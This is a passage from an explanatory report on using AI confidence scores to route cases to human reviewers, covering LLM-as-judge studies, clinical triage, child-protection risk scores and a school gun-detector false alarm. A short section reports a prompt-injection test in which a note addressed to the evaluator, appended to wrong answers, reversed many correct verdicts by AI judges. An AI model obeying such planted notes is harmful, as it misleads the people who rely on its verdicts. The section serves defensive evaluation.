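The reviewers judged the case correctly and whoever could overrule them was at fault if the plaintiffs are right about the safety team, whereas if OpenAI is right, its staff applied faulty criteria as written. The chat logs and internal records could help settle this, but they are also in dispute. British Columbia's privacy commissioner ordered OpenAI to hand over documents in September, and the company has asked a court to review the order, according to CityNews' *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting* (2026). OpenAI also wants the lawsuits heard in British Columbia, but the province argues in a filing that the most important evidence is in the United States (Capriel, 2026, *British Columbia Says OpenAI Shooting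 Suit Must Stay In US*).

If the province won, OpenAI would also have to pay for attacks it failed to report, but a user who received a needless police visit might have no similar claim. That would lead OpenAI to lower its reporting threshold, possibly too far, unless the law also gave wrongly reported users some remedy.

### Steps short of the police

The threshold for police referral is under pressure partly because there is so little between a ban and a referral. The measures OpenAI announced in October add a few steps. *ChatGPT teen safety* (Constantin, 2026) reports that ChatGPT will be able to end a conversation when someone fixates on violence or on seriously harming another person, and that OpenAI may pause the account if this happens repeatedly. Since July, OpenAI has alerted parents with linked accounts when it deactivates their child's account over violence, and it is working on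 similar alerts for paused accounts.

A needless message to a parent does less harm than a needless police visit, so OpenAI can justify messaging a parent at a lower level of risk. A message might have been the right response for someone like the Texan teenager, even if a referral to the police was not. But it is no use when the user is an adult or a teenager whose parents have not linked an account, and a parent may be the person in danger, as the shooter's mother was in Tumbler Ridge.

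## Can a language model's own confidence decide which cases a person reviews?

At OpenAI, a person reads a flagged conversation before anyone considers calling the police. Many organisations want their staff to read less, so they let a language model decide every case and send a person only the answers in which the model has low confidence. This saves work if most of the wrong answers are among the low-confidence ones, but if the model is often confident when it is wrong, nobody checks those errors.

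### Four sources of confidence

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and it computes a probability for every possible next token. If the answer is a single label such as "urgent", the probability of that label can serve as the model's confidence. This works less well for longer answers, because the probability depends on the wording as well as the content. A model that splits its probability between "heart attack" and "myocardial infarction" looks uncertain, although both mean the same thing. If the model writes out its reasoning first, it usually assigns a probability near 1 to the label that reasoning supports, even when the reasoning is wrong.

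Some newer systems return only probabilities. Jev, a service from TypeSafe, takes a text and a question with fixed answers and returns a probability for each answer. Li, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *JEV-as-a-Judge*, asked it the same 48 questions in several forms. The probability of the same answer differed by 0.055 on average between the two-label form and the yes-or-no form. A threshold set for one form may therefore be slightly wrong for another.

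The easiest way to get a model's confidence is to ask for it as a percentage. This works with any model, but the percentage is only more generated text. In one test by Li and colleagues, GPT-4.1 mini and GPT-5.4 judged whether 200 general answers contained false claims, with no reference text to check against. They were right 54% and 56% of the time, little better than chance, but their average confidence was 94% and 96%.

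A third method is to ask the question several times, or with the options in a different order, and see whether the answer changes. Simple repetition can be useless. Jev gave the same verdict in all 96 repeated requests, so every verdict would have looked certain, including the wrong ones. Reversing the order of the options reveals more, though it can't expose an error that the model makes in both orders. When Jev had to pick the better of two answers, swapping them changed its verdict in 95 of 1,850 pairs, and in 92 of those its confidence had already been below 0.9. Gemini 3.1 Pro, however, had a confidence of at least 0.9 in 52% of the pairs where its verdict changed. For Gemini, averaging the two orders made confidence a better guide to which answers were right, raising its AUROC from 0.817 to 0.905.

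The fourth method uses a separate statistical model to estimate how likely a person is to overturn an answer, without using the language model's self-reported confidence. It bases the estimate on how often people overturned similar answers. The method needs enough corrected cases of each kind, and any mistakes in those corrections carry over into its estimates.

### Why a few confidence values make review jump

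Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *READY or Not*, measured how much human review 16 AI systems would need to reach the same reliability. The systems answered 750 audit questions about patients' records, such as whether someone in intensive care had developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. Each gave one of four verdicts and a confidence in per cent. Cases below a threshold would go to a person, so that

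reliability = share accepted × accuracy of accepted verdicts + share reviewed × accuracy after review

The researchers assumed that people would get 90% of cases right, whichever cases they received, rather than having anyone review them. They used half of the cases to choose the threshold that required the least review while beating the target by five percentage points, a margin meant to allow for luck in that half. They then tested the threshold on the other half. The system passed if the lower 95% confidence bound on its reliability on those cases reached the target.

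These are some of the results for a target of 76%. The accuracy and AUROC come from the first half of the cases, and the rest come from the second.

| System | Accuracy without review | AUROC of confidence | Cases reviewed | Reliability with review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 75.7% | 0.680 | 22.4% | 83.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 72.5% | 0.681 | 29.6% | 85.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 72.8% | 0.601 | 39.2% | 82.8% |
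| MiniMax-M3 | 66.4% | 0.676 | 33.9% | 80.9% |
| Qwen-3.7-Plus | 66.4% | 0.711 | 61.9% | 87.4% |
| GLM-5.2 | 75.7% | 0.652 | 10.9% | 76.2% (failed) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 70.9% | 0.563 | 100% | 90.0% |

Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.4 were about equally accurate, but GPT-5.4 needed a third more review because its confidence was worse at separating right answers from wrong ones. Across all 16 systems, accuracy was almost uncorrelated with this ability (−0.12), so ranking systems by accuracy doesn't reliably show how much review each will need.

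The 100% for Gemini 3.1 Pro has a different cause. It used only five distinct confidence values, and a threshold can't separate cases that share a value. Suppose a model gives a confidence of 100% in 73% of cases, and 75% of those answers are right. Reviewing all the other cases gives a reliability of 0.73 × 0.75 + 0.27 × 0.90, or 79%. If the organisation needs 81%, the next possible threshold sends every case to a person.

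The same problem makes the review rate jump when the target changes slightly. GLM-5.2 failed with a review rate of 10.9%. It would have needed a safety margin of 7.5 points instead of five to pass, which would have nearly tripled its review rate to 32.0%. Qwen-3.7-Plus ranked its answers better than the equally accurate MiniMax-M3 but needed far more review, because the nearest usable threshold overshot the target by 11 points. Chatrath and colleagues therefore recommend comparing systems over a range of targets. Asking a model for decimals would help only if the extra digits carried information. A second signal, such as whether the verdict stays the same when the question is reordered, might separate cases with tied scores.

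At a target of 85%, every system sent more than 90% of cases to a person. This is weak evidence about the systems because, with the margin, the threshold had to reach 90% accuracy in the first half of the cases. The study assumes exactly that accuracy for reviewers, and no group of accepted verdicts was that accurate. The assumption about reviewers also matters at lower targets. At a target of 76%, Opus 5 would still have passed if reviewers had been right only 69% of the time, but GPT-5.6 Luna would have passed only if they were right at least 89% of the time.

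### Passing doubtful verdicts to a stronger model

Routing by confidence is easier to test when the second reviewer is also a model. Li and colleagues gave the model Jev pairs of answers and asked which was better. Jev judged each pair in both orders, and if its average confidence was below a threshold, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra decided instead, without access to Jev's verdict. A judgment by Jev costs less than 0.5% as much as one by GPT-6 Astra, so nearly all the cost comes from the pairs sent to GPT-6 Astra.

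The researchers used 96 labelled pairs to choose a threshold of 0.9, then applied it to 1,610 other pairs from two benchmarks, RewardBench and JudgeBench. RewardBench mostly tests ordinary preferences about chat, safety and reasoning, while JudgeBench tests whether an answer is correct in fields such as mathematics and coding. In a later live test on 570 pairs from two new sets, they chose a threshold of 0.95 for one set and 0.99 for the other.

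| Pairs | Jev alone | Jev, then GPT-6 | GPT-6 alone | Passed to GPT-6 | Cost compared with GPT-6 alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench (1,340) | 92.8% | 93.7% | 92.4% | 25% | 27% |
| JudgeBench (270) | 81.3% | 92.2% | 93.0% | 65% | 67% |
| New sets (570) | 76.1% | 90.2% | 90.2% | 74% | 76% |

On RewardBench, the combination of Jev and GPT-6 beat GPT-6 alone because the two models made different mistakes and Jev had low confidence in most of the verdicts it got wrong. On the new sets, Jev was 14 points less accurate than GPT-6, and the combination matched GPT-6 only by using GPT-6 for three quarters of the pairs.

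In *To Jev or Not to Jev*, Subramanian (2026) found a similar pattern with newer models. Jev or a competing model judged first, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 took the doubtful cases. On LLMBar, a test of how well answers follow instructions, the combination matched Opus's accuracy of 91.7% while sending Opus 17% of cases. On JudgeBench, it sent Opus 60% of cases and reached 92.3%, two points below Opus alone.

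Escalating a case from one model to another can't correct an error that both make. Jev was wrong on 75 of the 350 JudgeBench pairs in its first run, and GPT-6 made the same mistake on 15 of those 75. Li and colleagues also cite an experiment by Rao and Callison-Burch in which three other low-priced models repeated nearly all of Jev's most confident errors. Agreement between models is therefore weak evidence that a verdict is right.

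### How many labelled cases does the threshold need?

Li and colleagues wanted the cheapest threshold that would cost at most two points of accuracy compared with GPT-6 alone. For each labelled pair, let d be 1 if the combination is right and GPT-6 is wrong, −1 if it is the other way round, and 0 if they agree. The obvious rule is to accept a threshold if the average of d is at least −0.02. The stricter rule also allows for the size of the sample:

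average of d − 1.645 × (standard deviation of d ÷ √n) ≥ −0.02

where n is the number of labelled pairs. If the combination loses two of 100 pairs and gains none, the average is exactly −0.02, and the obvious rule accepts the threshold. The left side of the stricter rule is about −0.043, so it rejects the threshold and tries a higher one.

In 40% to 50% of 2,000 simulated draws of labelled pairs, the obvious rule chose a threshold that lost more than two points, regardless of how many labels it had. Most of the labelled pairs came from RewardBench, where a low threshold is safe, but the rule applied the same threshold to JudgeBench. With 96 labels, the stricter rule reduced the failures to about 5% of draws, and choosing a separate threshold for each benchmark reduced them to 0.6%.

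The failure also occurred outside the simulation. When GPT-5.6 was the second judge, the obvious rule gave a threshold of 0.7 based on 96 pairs, only 32 of them from JudgeBench. On new JudgeBench pairs, the combination was 4.8 points less accurate than GPT-5.6 alone. About 100 labelled cases can be enough, but only if they come from the work the threshold will govern. The simulation drew its labels and test cases from the same pool, so an organisation whose cases change over time will need more labelled cases.

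### Learning confidence from clinicians' corrections

Cancer patients often receive several treatments in succession, which researchers number as lines of therapy so that they can compare patients at the same stage. It can be hard to tell from a record whether a change of drugs starts a new line. In *Scaling large language model-assisted line-of-therapy adjudication* (Oni, Sengupta and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5 mini decided this for 780 changes in the records of 136 people with multiple myeloma, a blood cancer. The model disagreed with clinicians' earlier decisions in 56 cases.

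Switches to a different class of drug made up 63% of the changes but only 5% of the errors. Repeats of the same treatment made up 6% of the changes and 23% of the errors, because a pause and restart can mean either a break from treatment or a relapse. The model's stated confidence reflected little of this difference, as the model rated its confidence at least 8 out of 10 for 96% of its decisions.

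The researchers, who work at the drug company Bristol Myers Squibb, replaced this score with an estimate built from corrections. Suppose clinicians have checked 18 repeats and found that five started a new line. The software estimates the chance of a new line as (5 + 1) ÷ (18 + 2), or 30%. If the model decides that another repeat is a new line, its starting chance of being wrong is 70%. The software then looks at how often clinicians overturned this same decision in similar cases, giving the starting estimate the weight of four cases. If they overturned three of six, the chance of an error becomes

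(3 + 4 × 0.70) ÷ (6 + 4) = 0.58

and the confidence is 0.42. The confidence for a patient is the product of the values for all the decisions in that patient's record. Clinicians review the patients with the lowest confidence, and the software updates its estimates after each round.

In a simulation, the researchers counted how many patients clinicians would have to review to reduce the share of all patients with an uncorrected error to 5% or less.

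| Order of review | Patients reviewed |
|---|---|
| Random | 81.9% |
| Lowest stated confidence first | 62.2% |
| Lowest confidence from corrections first | 44.6% |
| Only patients with errors (impossible in practice) | 29.8% |

All four methods also fed the clinicians' decisions back to the model as examples, so the differences come from the choice of patients.

A team can't see how much error remains, so it needs an estimate to know when to stop reviewing. The estimate from the model's stated confidence was far too high. It fell below 5% only after clinicians had reviewed 84% of the patients, 21 percentage points later than the true error did. The estimate from corrections was also too high, reaching 5% after 56% of patients when the true error had reached it after 42%. But it followed the true error much more closely, with an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.058, against 0.278 for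 stated confidence.

The model overstated the remaining error despite its high scores, probably because multiplying the scores for each patient's decisions turned a small understatement in each score into a large one for the whole record. Patients had nearly six changes of treatment on average. A score of nine out of ten on each of six decisions gives a confidence of 53% for the whole record. The model was actually right on 93% of single decisions, which would give about 65%.

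Oni and colleagues did not compare their estimate with recalibrated stated scores, which might have closed part of the gap. The simulation also drew 100 overlapping groups from the same 136 patients, so its narrow margins of error don't show how well the method would work elsewhere. New kinds of treatment would be a particular problem, because clinicians would have corrected few similar cases.

### Urgency labels that crowd the middle

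An urgency level is a risk score with only a few values. When a chatbot gives one directly to a patient, there may be no reviewer. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, cited earlier for its finding on missed emergencies, used 60 written cases from 21 clinical fields. Three physicians independently assigned each case to one of four urgency levels. The researchers then presented each case in 16 versions, for example by changing the patient's sex or race, or by including test results or a relative's comment.

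*Artificial Intelligence Health Tools for the General Public Fall Short*, an article from the American Academy of Family Physicians, reports that ChatGPT Health rated 52% of emergencies too low and 65% of non-urgent cases too high, but did well on the two levels in between. It recognised strokes and severe allergic reactions, yet it told patients with impending respiratory failure or diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, to get an assessment within 24 to 48 hours. The study's lead author, Ashwin Ramaswamy, says in Digital Health's *ChatGPT Health fails to flag over 50% of medical emergencies* that the tool struggled when the danger was not immediately obvious.

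Moving every rating up one level would catch more emergencies but send even more people with minor complaints to urgent care. If an emergency and a less urgent case are both labeled "24 to 48 hours", no threshold on the label can separate them. Similarly, no confidence threshold could separate the cases to which Gemini gave the same confidence.

When family or friends played down the symptoms, the odds that the tool's advice changed in borderline cases were 11.7 times as high (95% confidence interval 3.7 to 36.6), and most changes were towards less urgent care. A developer could run each case with and without those comments and send it to a nurse if the advice differs. The tool also showed crisis messages more often to suicidal patients who described no specific method than to those who did. A lower threshold wouldn't correct that, because the tool ranks the two groups in the wrong order.

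Experts disagree about what the study shows. One of its peer reviewers considered the design rigorous but thought the pull towards the middle probably reflected the training data. The reply discussed earlier blames the requirement to answer with a single letter. Sumant Ranji, a physician at the University of California, San Francisco, argues in *Insights from CODEX Director Sumant Ranji, MD, SFHM* that the decisive test is real-world triage, where he thinks human clinicians still do better. The 960 responses come from only 60 cases, so a few difficult emergencies could account for much of the 52%.

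Other tests have found much lower rates, with different cases and definitions. *Patient-Facing AI System for Symptom Guidance Using Simulated Encounters and Physician Review* reports that an assistant rated 28 of 406 urgent cases (6.9%) too low and 40 of 364 less urgent ones (11.0%) too high. The researchers had decided in advance that the upper end of the confidence interval for urgent cases had to be below 5%. It was 9.8%, so the assistant failed. In *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models*, a test on respiratory questions, 4 of 50 high-risk cases were rated too low by ChatGPT-5.5, 8 by Gemini 3.5 Flash and 11 by Grok 4.1. The rate for ChatGPT-5.5 was 8% for high-risk cases but 4.7% over all 150 cases, so an average across urgency levels makes a system look safer than it is for the sickest patients. *Patient safety and health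 equity of AI-enabled triage tools in primary care*, a systematic review, gives ranges of 2% to 17.2% for ratings too low and 8% to 29% for ratings too high, and warns that the lowest figure may reflect a stricter definition.

A model's confidence would not necessarily identify these errors. In the psychiatric test by Weilnhammer and colleagues, confidence identified none of the 23 missed emergencies.

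### When do confident errors escape?

Jev roughly matched GPT-6 when the text contained what it needed to reach a verdict, for example when checking an answer against supplied evidence. When it had to work out the answer itself, it trailed by 7 points on expert knowledge, 14 on mathematics and 28 on logic puzzles. This weakness costs money but does limited harm as long as confidence falls with accuracy, as it mostly did on JudgeBench.

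The more dangerous cases are those in which the model is wrong but its confidence stays high. Among the verdicts that Jev gave with a confidence of at least 0.9, 7.9% were wrong when the wrong answer was more elaborately written than the right one, compared with 1.5% when the right answer was more elaborate. A threshold of 0.99 reduced the errors to 5 in 354 but sent 76% of these pairs to GPT-6.

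People can also mislead a model on purpose. Subramanian added a note addressed to the evaluator at the end of the wrong answer. The note reversed 23% of correct verdicts by Jev, 49% by another model, Mercury-Decide, and none by a third, DReX-Max. An agency that screens claims written by people who want them approved should test for this before it relies on any confidence value.

Giving a model better information can help more than choosing a better threshold. Jev's accuracy on JudgeBench rose from 82.3% to 91.4% when Subramanian gave it reference answers written by GPT-5.6, because it only had to compare answers instead of working them out. A stronger model has to write each reference, so this saves money mainly when there are many answers to the same question.

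Whether the remaining errors are acceptable depends on their cost. On RewardBench, 20 of the 1,130 verdicts that Jev gave with a confidence of at least 0.9 were wrong (1.8%). If an error costs less than about 56 times as much as a review, leaving all these verdicts unchecked is cheaper than having a perfect reviewer check them all. For the pairs with an elaborate wrong answer, the limit is about 13 times. These limits may be somewhat too low, because some apparent errors are mistakes in the benchmarks' labels. On a set of factual questions, a person re-examined 26 answers that both Jev and GPT-6 had apparently misjudged and found that the evidence did not support the label for 24 of them.

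Sorting documents or comparing chatbot answers will often meet such a limit. Missing a medical emergency is far worse than having a nurse do 56 short reviews, so in triage it makes sense to add a case to the nurse's queue when the model's confidence is low, but not to leave one out just because its confidence is high.

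## Do human reviewers correct a wrong score?

Sending a doubtful case to a nurse helps only if the nurse corrects a wrong score. The cost rule for thresholds assumed that a reviewer recognises a fixed share of true cases, whatever the score. But reviewers usually see the score or label before they decide, and it can influence what they look for.

In the clinic example, the assistant could leave the postnatal message in the routine queue for any of four reasons. She may trust the label "medium" and look no further, which researchers call automation bias. She may have stopped taking labels seriously after opening too many urgent-looking messages that turned out to be harmless, which is known as alert fatigue. She may have only a few seconds for each of her sixty messages. Or she may read carefully and still get it wrong because her screen doesn't show that the sender gave birth nine days ago.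 Training might make her more sceptical of labels, but it can't give her more time or show her the date of the birth.

### Staff who saw wrong scores

*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) describes two kinds of error caused by automation bias: omission errors, where a person fails to act because the system raised no flag, and commission errors, where a person acts on a wrong flag despite evidence against it. Deliberately giving child-protection staff false scores in real cases to test for these errors would be unethical, but in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, a software fault caused staff to be shown wrong scores.

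The county's hotline staff decide which reports of child abuse or neglect to investigate. Since August 2016 they have seen a score from 1 to 20, calculated from official records, that predicts whether the authorities will remove the child from home or receive another report. If the predicted risk of removal is 18 or higher, the software labels the case a "mandatory" investigation, and staff need a supervisor's approval to close it. Some database queries wrongly returned zeros, so the score staff saw sometimes differed from the one the model should have produced. De-Arteaga and colleagues recalculated the scores and compared them with staff's decisions up to the end of 2017.

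Staff investigated 66% of the cases labelled mandatory and 57% of those given the label by mistake, compared with about 45% of cases overall. They resisted the wrong labels to some extent, but still investigated these cases more often than cases overall. The label may not explain the whole difference, since many of the mislabelled cases probably deserved fairly high scores anyway.

Staff did better when the score was too low. When the displayed score was 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60% of the cases that should have scored higher and about 30% of the others. The home visits suggest that they chose well. Social workers accepted for services more than half of the investigated cases whose scores were too low, but only 15% of the other investigated cases in that range.

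These staff had advantages that many reviewers lack. They heard the allegation, could open the correct records, and had learned to do the job without a score. A newcomer who has always worked with a score might be less likely to notice when it is wrong. Most of the errors were also small, and the "correct" score was only the model's intended prediction, which could still be wrong about the child.

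### What changes when staff can see a score?

*Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) reports a randomised trial in a Colorado county that tested whether a risk score helps children. Between November 2020 and March 2022, teams of about five social workers discussed reports concerning 4,681 children. For a random half of the households, the teams could see a score from 1 to 20 for the risk that the authorities would remove the child from home within two years. The score summarised the family's history but ignored the new allegation, which the team had just heard. Staff did not have to use the score, but their notes show they consulted it in at least 73% of decisions when it was available.

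Children in the group with scores had 21% fewer later hospital admissions for injuries. Chance could explain this result (p = 0.068), and the 95% confidence interval runs from a fall of about 43% to a rise of about 2%. An index combining six kinds of hospital visit linked to maltreatment fell by 0.05 standard deviations (p = 0.046). The share of children among the worst 1% on this index fell from 1.5% to about 0.6%, although the researchers had not planned that comparison.

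The teams achieved this without following the score. They did not investigate more families overall or more children with high scores. Their notes suggest they talked more about family structure and what had changed since earlier reports, probably because they spent less effort piecing together the family's history. The benefits were greatest in complex cases. This suggests that a score can help people who have evidence the model lacks, even when they often disagree with the score.

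Seeing the score may also have corrected staff decisions. Teams that didn't see the scores investigated Black children with below-average scores far more often than other children with similar scores. This gap nearly disappeared when teams saw the scores, but the sample contained only 170 Black children, so the finding needs to be replicated. Earlier versions of the paper also reported highly statistically significant reductions in health gaps between groups, but Grimon and Mills traced that result to a statistical software error. The estimated reductions are still large but could be due to chance.

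In a second trial, the score had the most influence at the top of the scale (Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo, 2026, *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector*). Over 14 months, supervisors in Northampton County received scores for a randomly chosen share of 4,752 child referrals. Having the scores increased foster-care placements and services for the children at highest predicted risk and changed little for the others. It also reduced later reports of maltreatment.

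### A score that only some teams could see

*Predictive Algorithms in the Frontlines of the Administrative State* (Haim and Vaithianathan, 2026), a study of everyday use, found the opposite pattern. It analysed about 130,000 observations, one for each child in each report, from a large county in the western United States. The county introduced a risk score in December 2021, but for technical reasons only teams that met in the morning could see it, so the afternoon teams served as a comparison.

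Access to the score reduced the share of low-risk reports that teams investigated, but did not noticeably change the share for higher-risk reports. The score's influence faded over time. In one analysis, before adjusting for other differences between cases, the investigation rate fell by about five or six percentage points in the three lower risk categories and rose by one or two points in the two highest.

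The evidence is weaker than the number of observations suggests. Because the timestamps were unreliable, the researchers could not tell morning from afternoon sessions before the score was introduced, so they acknowledge that they could not simply compare how the two groups changed. Their main estimates of the effect of using the score rest on only 6,845 observations, and supervisors chose when to use it. After the launch, morning teams investigated a larger share of reports than afternoon teams (48% against 37%), so the reported reduction depends on how the analysis accounts for other differences. Vaithianathan also develops such tools, including the one in the Colorado trial, which is a reason for caution, although a developer would be unlikely to hope for a small, fading effect.

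| Study | Lower scores | Highest scores |
|---|---|---|
| De-Arteaga and colleagues | Fewer investigations | More investigations |
| Grimon and Mills | Little overall change | No increase in investigations |
| Baron and colleagues | Little change | More placements and services |
| Haim and Vaithianathan | Fewer investigations | No clear change |

The results differ partly because each place used the scores differently. In Allegheny County, staff needed permission to close the highest-scoring cases, whereas the Colorado teams could ignore the score. The Northampton supervisors were deciding which cases needed closer scrutiny, and the outcomes included placements and services as well as reports. An organisation therefore can't predict from a model's accuracy alone how its staff will respond to a score.

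### Should staff follow the score more often?

Haim and Vaithianathan found that, in their data, a rule based on the score would have predicted removals better than the staff's decisions did. They suggest that agencies consider investigating every case in the top two risk categories unless the team gives reasons not to. Grimon and Mills simulated similar rules for Colorado and concluded that staff with access to the score would probably do better than the score alone.

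The Colorado evidence is more relevant to this question because it uses hospital records to measure harm to children. Staff have to decide whether another investigation would help, not predict removals, and a child with a high score may already have an open case. In Colorado, 30% of the children with the highest score had been through an investigation in the previous year. A rule that sends investigators to every child with the highest score would use a prediction of removal as if it were a prediction of benefit, which is the first of the five faults. But the simulation can't settle the matter, because no group in the trial followed such a rule.

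Requiring staff to write down their reasons could still be useful if the rule applied whether or not they followed the score. If only those who disagree have to explain, the easiest choice for a busy team is to agree. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite research in which people who had to answer for their decisions showed less automation bias.

### Too little time and too many alarms

Teams in the western county had an hour to discuss up to four reports, or about 15 minutes each. On busy days, a supervisor decided any remaining cases alone. Earlier research reviewed by De-Arteaga and colleagues suggests that time pressure and complex tasks make people rely more on automated advice. None of the child-protection studies varied the time available, so they can't show how many errors an extra ten minutes would prevent. The Colorado trial suggests another way to help, since the score appears to have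 let teams use their time better without noticeably changing the length of discussions.

False alarms can have the opposite effect to time pressure, because people who repeatedly see an algorithm make the same mistake tend to rely on it less, even when it is more accurate than they are. Someone who has to check dozens of high sepsis scores to find one patient about to become septic has good reason to expect the next one to be a false alarm. Dismissing each alert quickly may be right most of the time, but the reviewer will then dismiss the real case too.

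Alert fatigue could explain why the score's effect faded in the western county, but so could other changes. Staff kept looking at the score, since its recorded use rose while its influence fell. They may have stopped taking it seriously or learned to recognise low-risk cases without it. Haim and Vaithianathan also consider it possible that the score became less accurate. These explanations require different responses, and the uptake figures don't show which is correct.

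### The cancelled alert in Baltimore County

On 20 October 2025, police pointed guns at a 16-year-old outside Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland, and handcuffed him because a gun-detection system had flagged him. He had been eating crisps. Staff had corrected the system's mistake before the police set out.

The system, Omnilert, scans school camera footage for guns. According to The Banner, a Baltimore news organisation, the company's monitors first checked the image and passed it on. The school system's timeline, also reported by The Banner, shows that the alert arrived at 7.04 p.m. and that the school system's safety staff cancelled it within about two minutes. At 7.17 the principal told the police officer assigned to the school about the alert. The officer called for support, and police arrived at 7.23. The school system said the principal did not know about the cancellation.

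Four students who were detained have since sued the school system, the police and Omnilert. According to IBTimes UK's *AI Flags Bag of Doritos as Gun*, their complaint alleges that three officials, including a police sergeant, recognised the crisp packet and cancelled the alert. If so, someone in the police department had recognised the mistake before other officers drew their guns. The complaint also alleges that the principal received an automatic cancellation notice, then opened the original alert and sent a screenshot to the school's officer. WMAR-2 News' *Students sue Baltimore County schools, police* reports the students' claim that she overrode the cancellation. No court has ruled on these allegations. The official timeline and the complaint both put the cancellation well before the search, although CBS News' *Baltimore County students sue over AI system* places it afterwards.

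The safety staff had a clear image and enough time, and they didn't defer to the detector. According to the school system, the principal didn't know the result of their review, while according to the students, she knew but didn't act on it. In either case, cancelling the alert did not stop someone outside the safety office from passing it to the police. A better detector would have prevented this false alarm, but the fault was in the escalation path, so the same failure could follow the next one. Omnilert now says that "a canceled alert must stay canceled". One way to ensure this would be to require anyone forwarding an alert to confirm its current status with the safety office first.

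The Banner reports that Maryland's inspector general for education found no bias in the system and concluded that the student's hand movement, not the crisp packet, had triggered it. The inspector general recommended more training, and Baltimore County Public Schools (2025) and the county police promised further steps to make sure staff understood what to do.

The inspector general also found that more than 99% of alerts in the county's schools were false positives, according to The New Republic's *Cops Detained Teens at Gunpoint After AI Misidentified Bag of Chips*. WSVN's *Maryland high students filed lawsuit after chips bag triggered armed police response* reports that these alerts did not require a police response. A positive predictive value below 1% may be acceptable for a flag that only prompts trained staff to look at a picture, but not for one that sends armed police.

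### Which reviewers add value?

Reviewers also differ in how well they spot a system's errors. Sinha and Pandey (2026), in *Knowing What You Know*, studied this in an accounting system where software suggests a category for each transaction and a bookkeeper confirms or changes it. Their data cover 541,621 reviews by 483 people over six months, in which bookkeepers confirmed 71% of the suggestions. Sinha and Pandey, who work for the company Docyt, counted a correction as right if no other reviewer later overturned it.

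The first attempt to identify good reviewers used a behaviour score, which was higher for people who worked fast and consistently and rarely changed their own decisions. Each pairing of a reviewer with a client had its own score, because a bookkeeper may know one client's accounts better than another's. Among the pairings with few self-corrections, 99.2% of corrections survived in one group and only 5.2% in another, but the second group had the higher behaviour score (76.2 against 70.1). Fast, decisive work can come from expertise or from not thinking, and a manager can't tell the two apart without checking the results.

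The difference between 99.2% and 5.2% is partly a product of the method, because the researchers divided the groups by whether at least 85% of corrections survived. The problem may also be small, since survival was between 98.5% and 99.4% at every length of experience. If those figures cover the same corrections, the poor group made at most about 1.6% of them. A wrong correction also counts as right if nobody checks it again. Survival varied little with experience, which suggests that seniority is a poor way to choose reviewers in this system, but doesn't show that training would fail.

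Sinha and Pandey also built a model that estimates whether a person will confirm each suggestion. When it sent the least certain 20% of transactions to people, 92.5% of those needed a correction. A reviewer with such a queue has good reason to read carefully, unlike someone whose alerts are almost all false. However, 29.1% of the suggestions that needed correcting were outside the queue and would have gone through unchecked.

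### Showing reviewers how often a score is wrong

One proposal is to show reviewers the error rate at each score. The assistant in the clinic might respond differently to "medium" if the screen also showed that about one in three messages with this score is an emergency. The Baltimore County complaint alleges that the alert carried a 90% confidence rating. Someone could easily read that as a 90% chance of a gun, although fewer than one in a hundred alerts had been real. Including that rate in the alert would have made it much harder to misread.

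The Colorado tool already displayed something similar. A corner of the screen showed the predicted chance of removal, which was only 14% for a score of 15 out of 20 and 48% for a score of 20. Staff knew that risk did not rise evenly with the score, but they seem to have discussed only the number from 1 to 20. Replacing the score with the percentage might work better than showing both.

The error rate should come from recent cases in the same organisation. The screen should also show what is being predicted, because a 14% chance that a child will be removed is different from a 14% chance that the child is in danger today. Reviewers also need to know how much harm a missed case could do, or a figure such as "99% of alerts are false" might encourage them to dismiss the next alert without checking it. None of the studies above compared reviewers who saw error rates with reviewers who didn't,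 so it is still only a reasonable guess that showing them helps.

### When does a score count as the decision?

European law has had to settle whether a decision still counts as automated when a person only signs off on it. Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data-protection regulation, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. There are exceptions, such as when the person has given explicit consent.

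SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates the probability that a person will repay a loan and passes it to banks. A woman who had been refused a loan asked SCHUFA to explain her score and erase data she considered wrong. The company described its method only in general terms, citing trade secrecy. It also argued that only the banks made decisions.

In December 2023, the EU Court of Justice ruled in *SCHUFA Holding (Scoring)* that a credit agency's calculation of a score can itself be an automated decision if a bank "draws strongly" on the score when deciding whether to enter into a contract. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score led to refusal in almost all cases. The judges reasoned that people would lose protection if only the bank's refusal counted as the decision, because the bank usually can't explain how the agency calculated the score.

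The ruling gives no percentage at which reliance becomes strong. How often staff accept a score, such as the 95% reported for VioGén, isn't enough to show whether they rely on it strongly. Evidence of what they do when the score is wrong would be more useful. In Allegheny County, staff closed 43% of the cases that were mistakenly given the mandatory label, which is hard to call automatic approval. A bank would find it much harder to show that a person made the decision if its staff refused almost everyone below a cutoff, including people with good evidence that their score was wrong.

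## How can an organisation find the cases its threshold missed?

A bank that refuses almost everyone below a cutoff never learns which of the people it refused would have repaid. Most review systems have the same gap, because the true outcome of a case usually becomes known only if somebody investigates it. Researchers call this the selective labels problem. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) traces its formal treatment in machine learning to a 2017 paper by Lakkaraju and colleagues. Medical researchers have long studied a closely related problem, verification bias, which arises when only the patients doctors select for a definitive test find out whether they have the disease.

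### How missed cases vanish from the records

Suppose an agency's caseload contains 500 true cases in a year. Reviewers open everything above the threshold and confirm 300 of them. The other 200 are below it, and the agency learns of 20 of those through complaints and tips. It therefore knows of 320 true cases and calculates its sensitivity as 300 ÷ 320, or 94%, when the real figure is 300 ÷ 500, or 60%.

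If the agency retrains the model on its records and enters every closed case as harmless, 180 true cases will be labelled harmless. The new model will learn to give such cases low scores, so even fewer of them will reach a reviewer. Leaving unreviewed cases out of the training data avoids the false labels, but then the model has hardly any examples from below the threshold.

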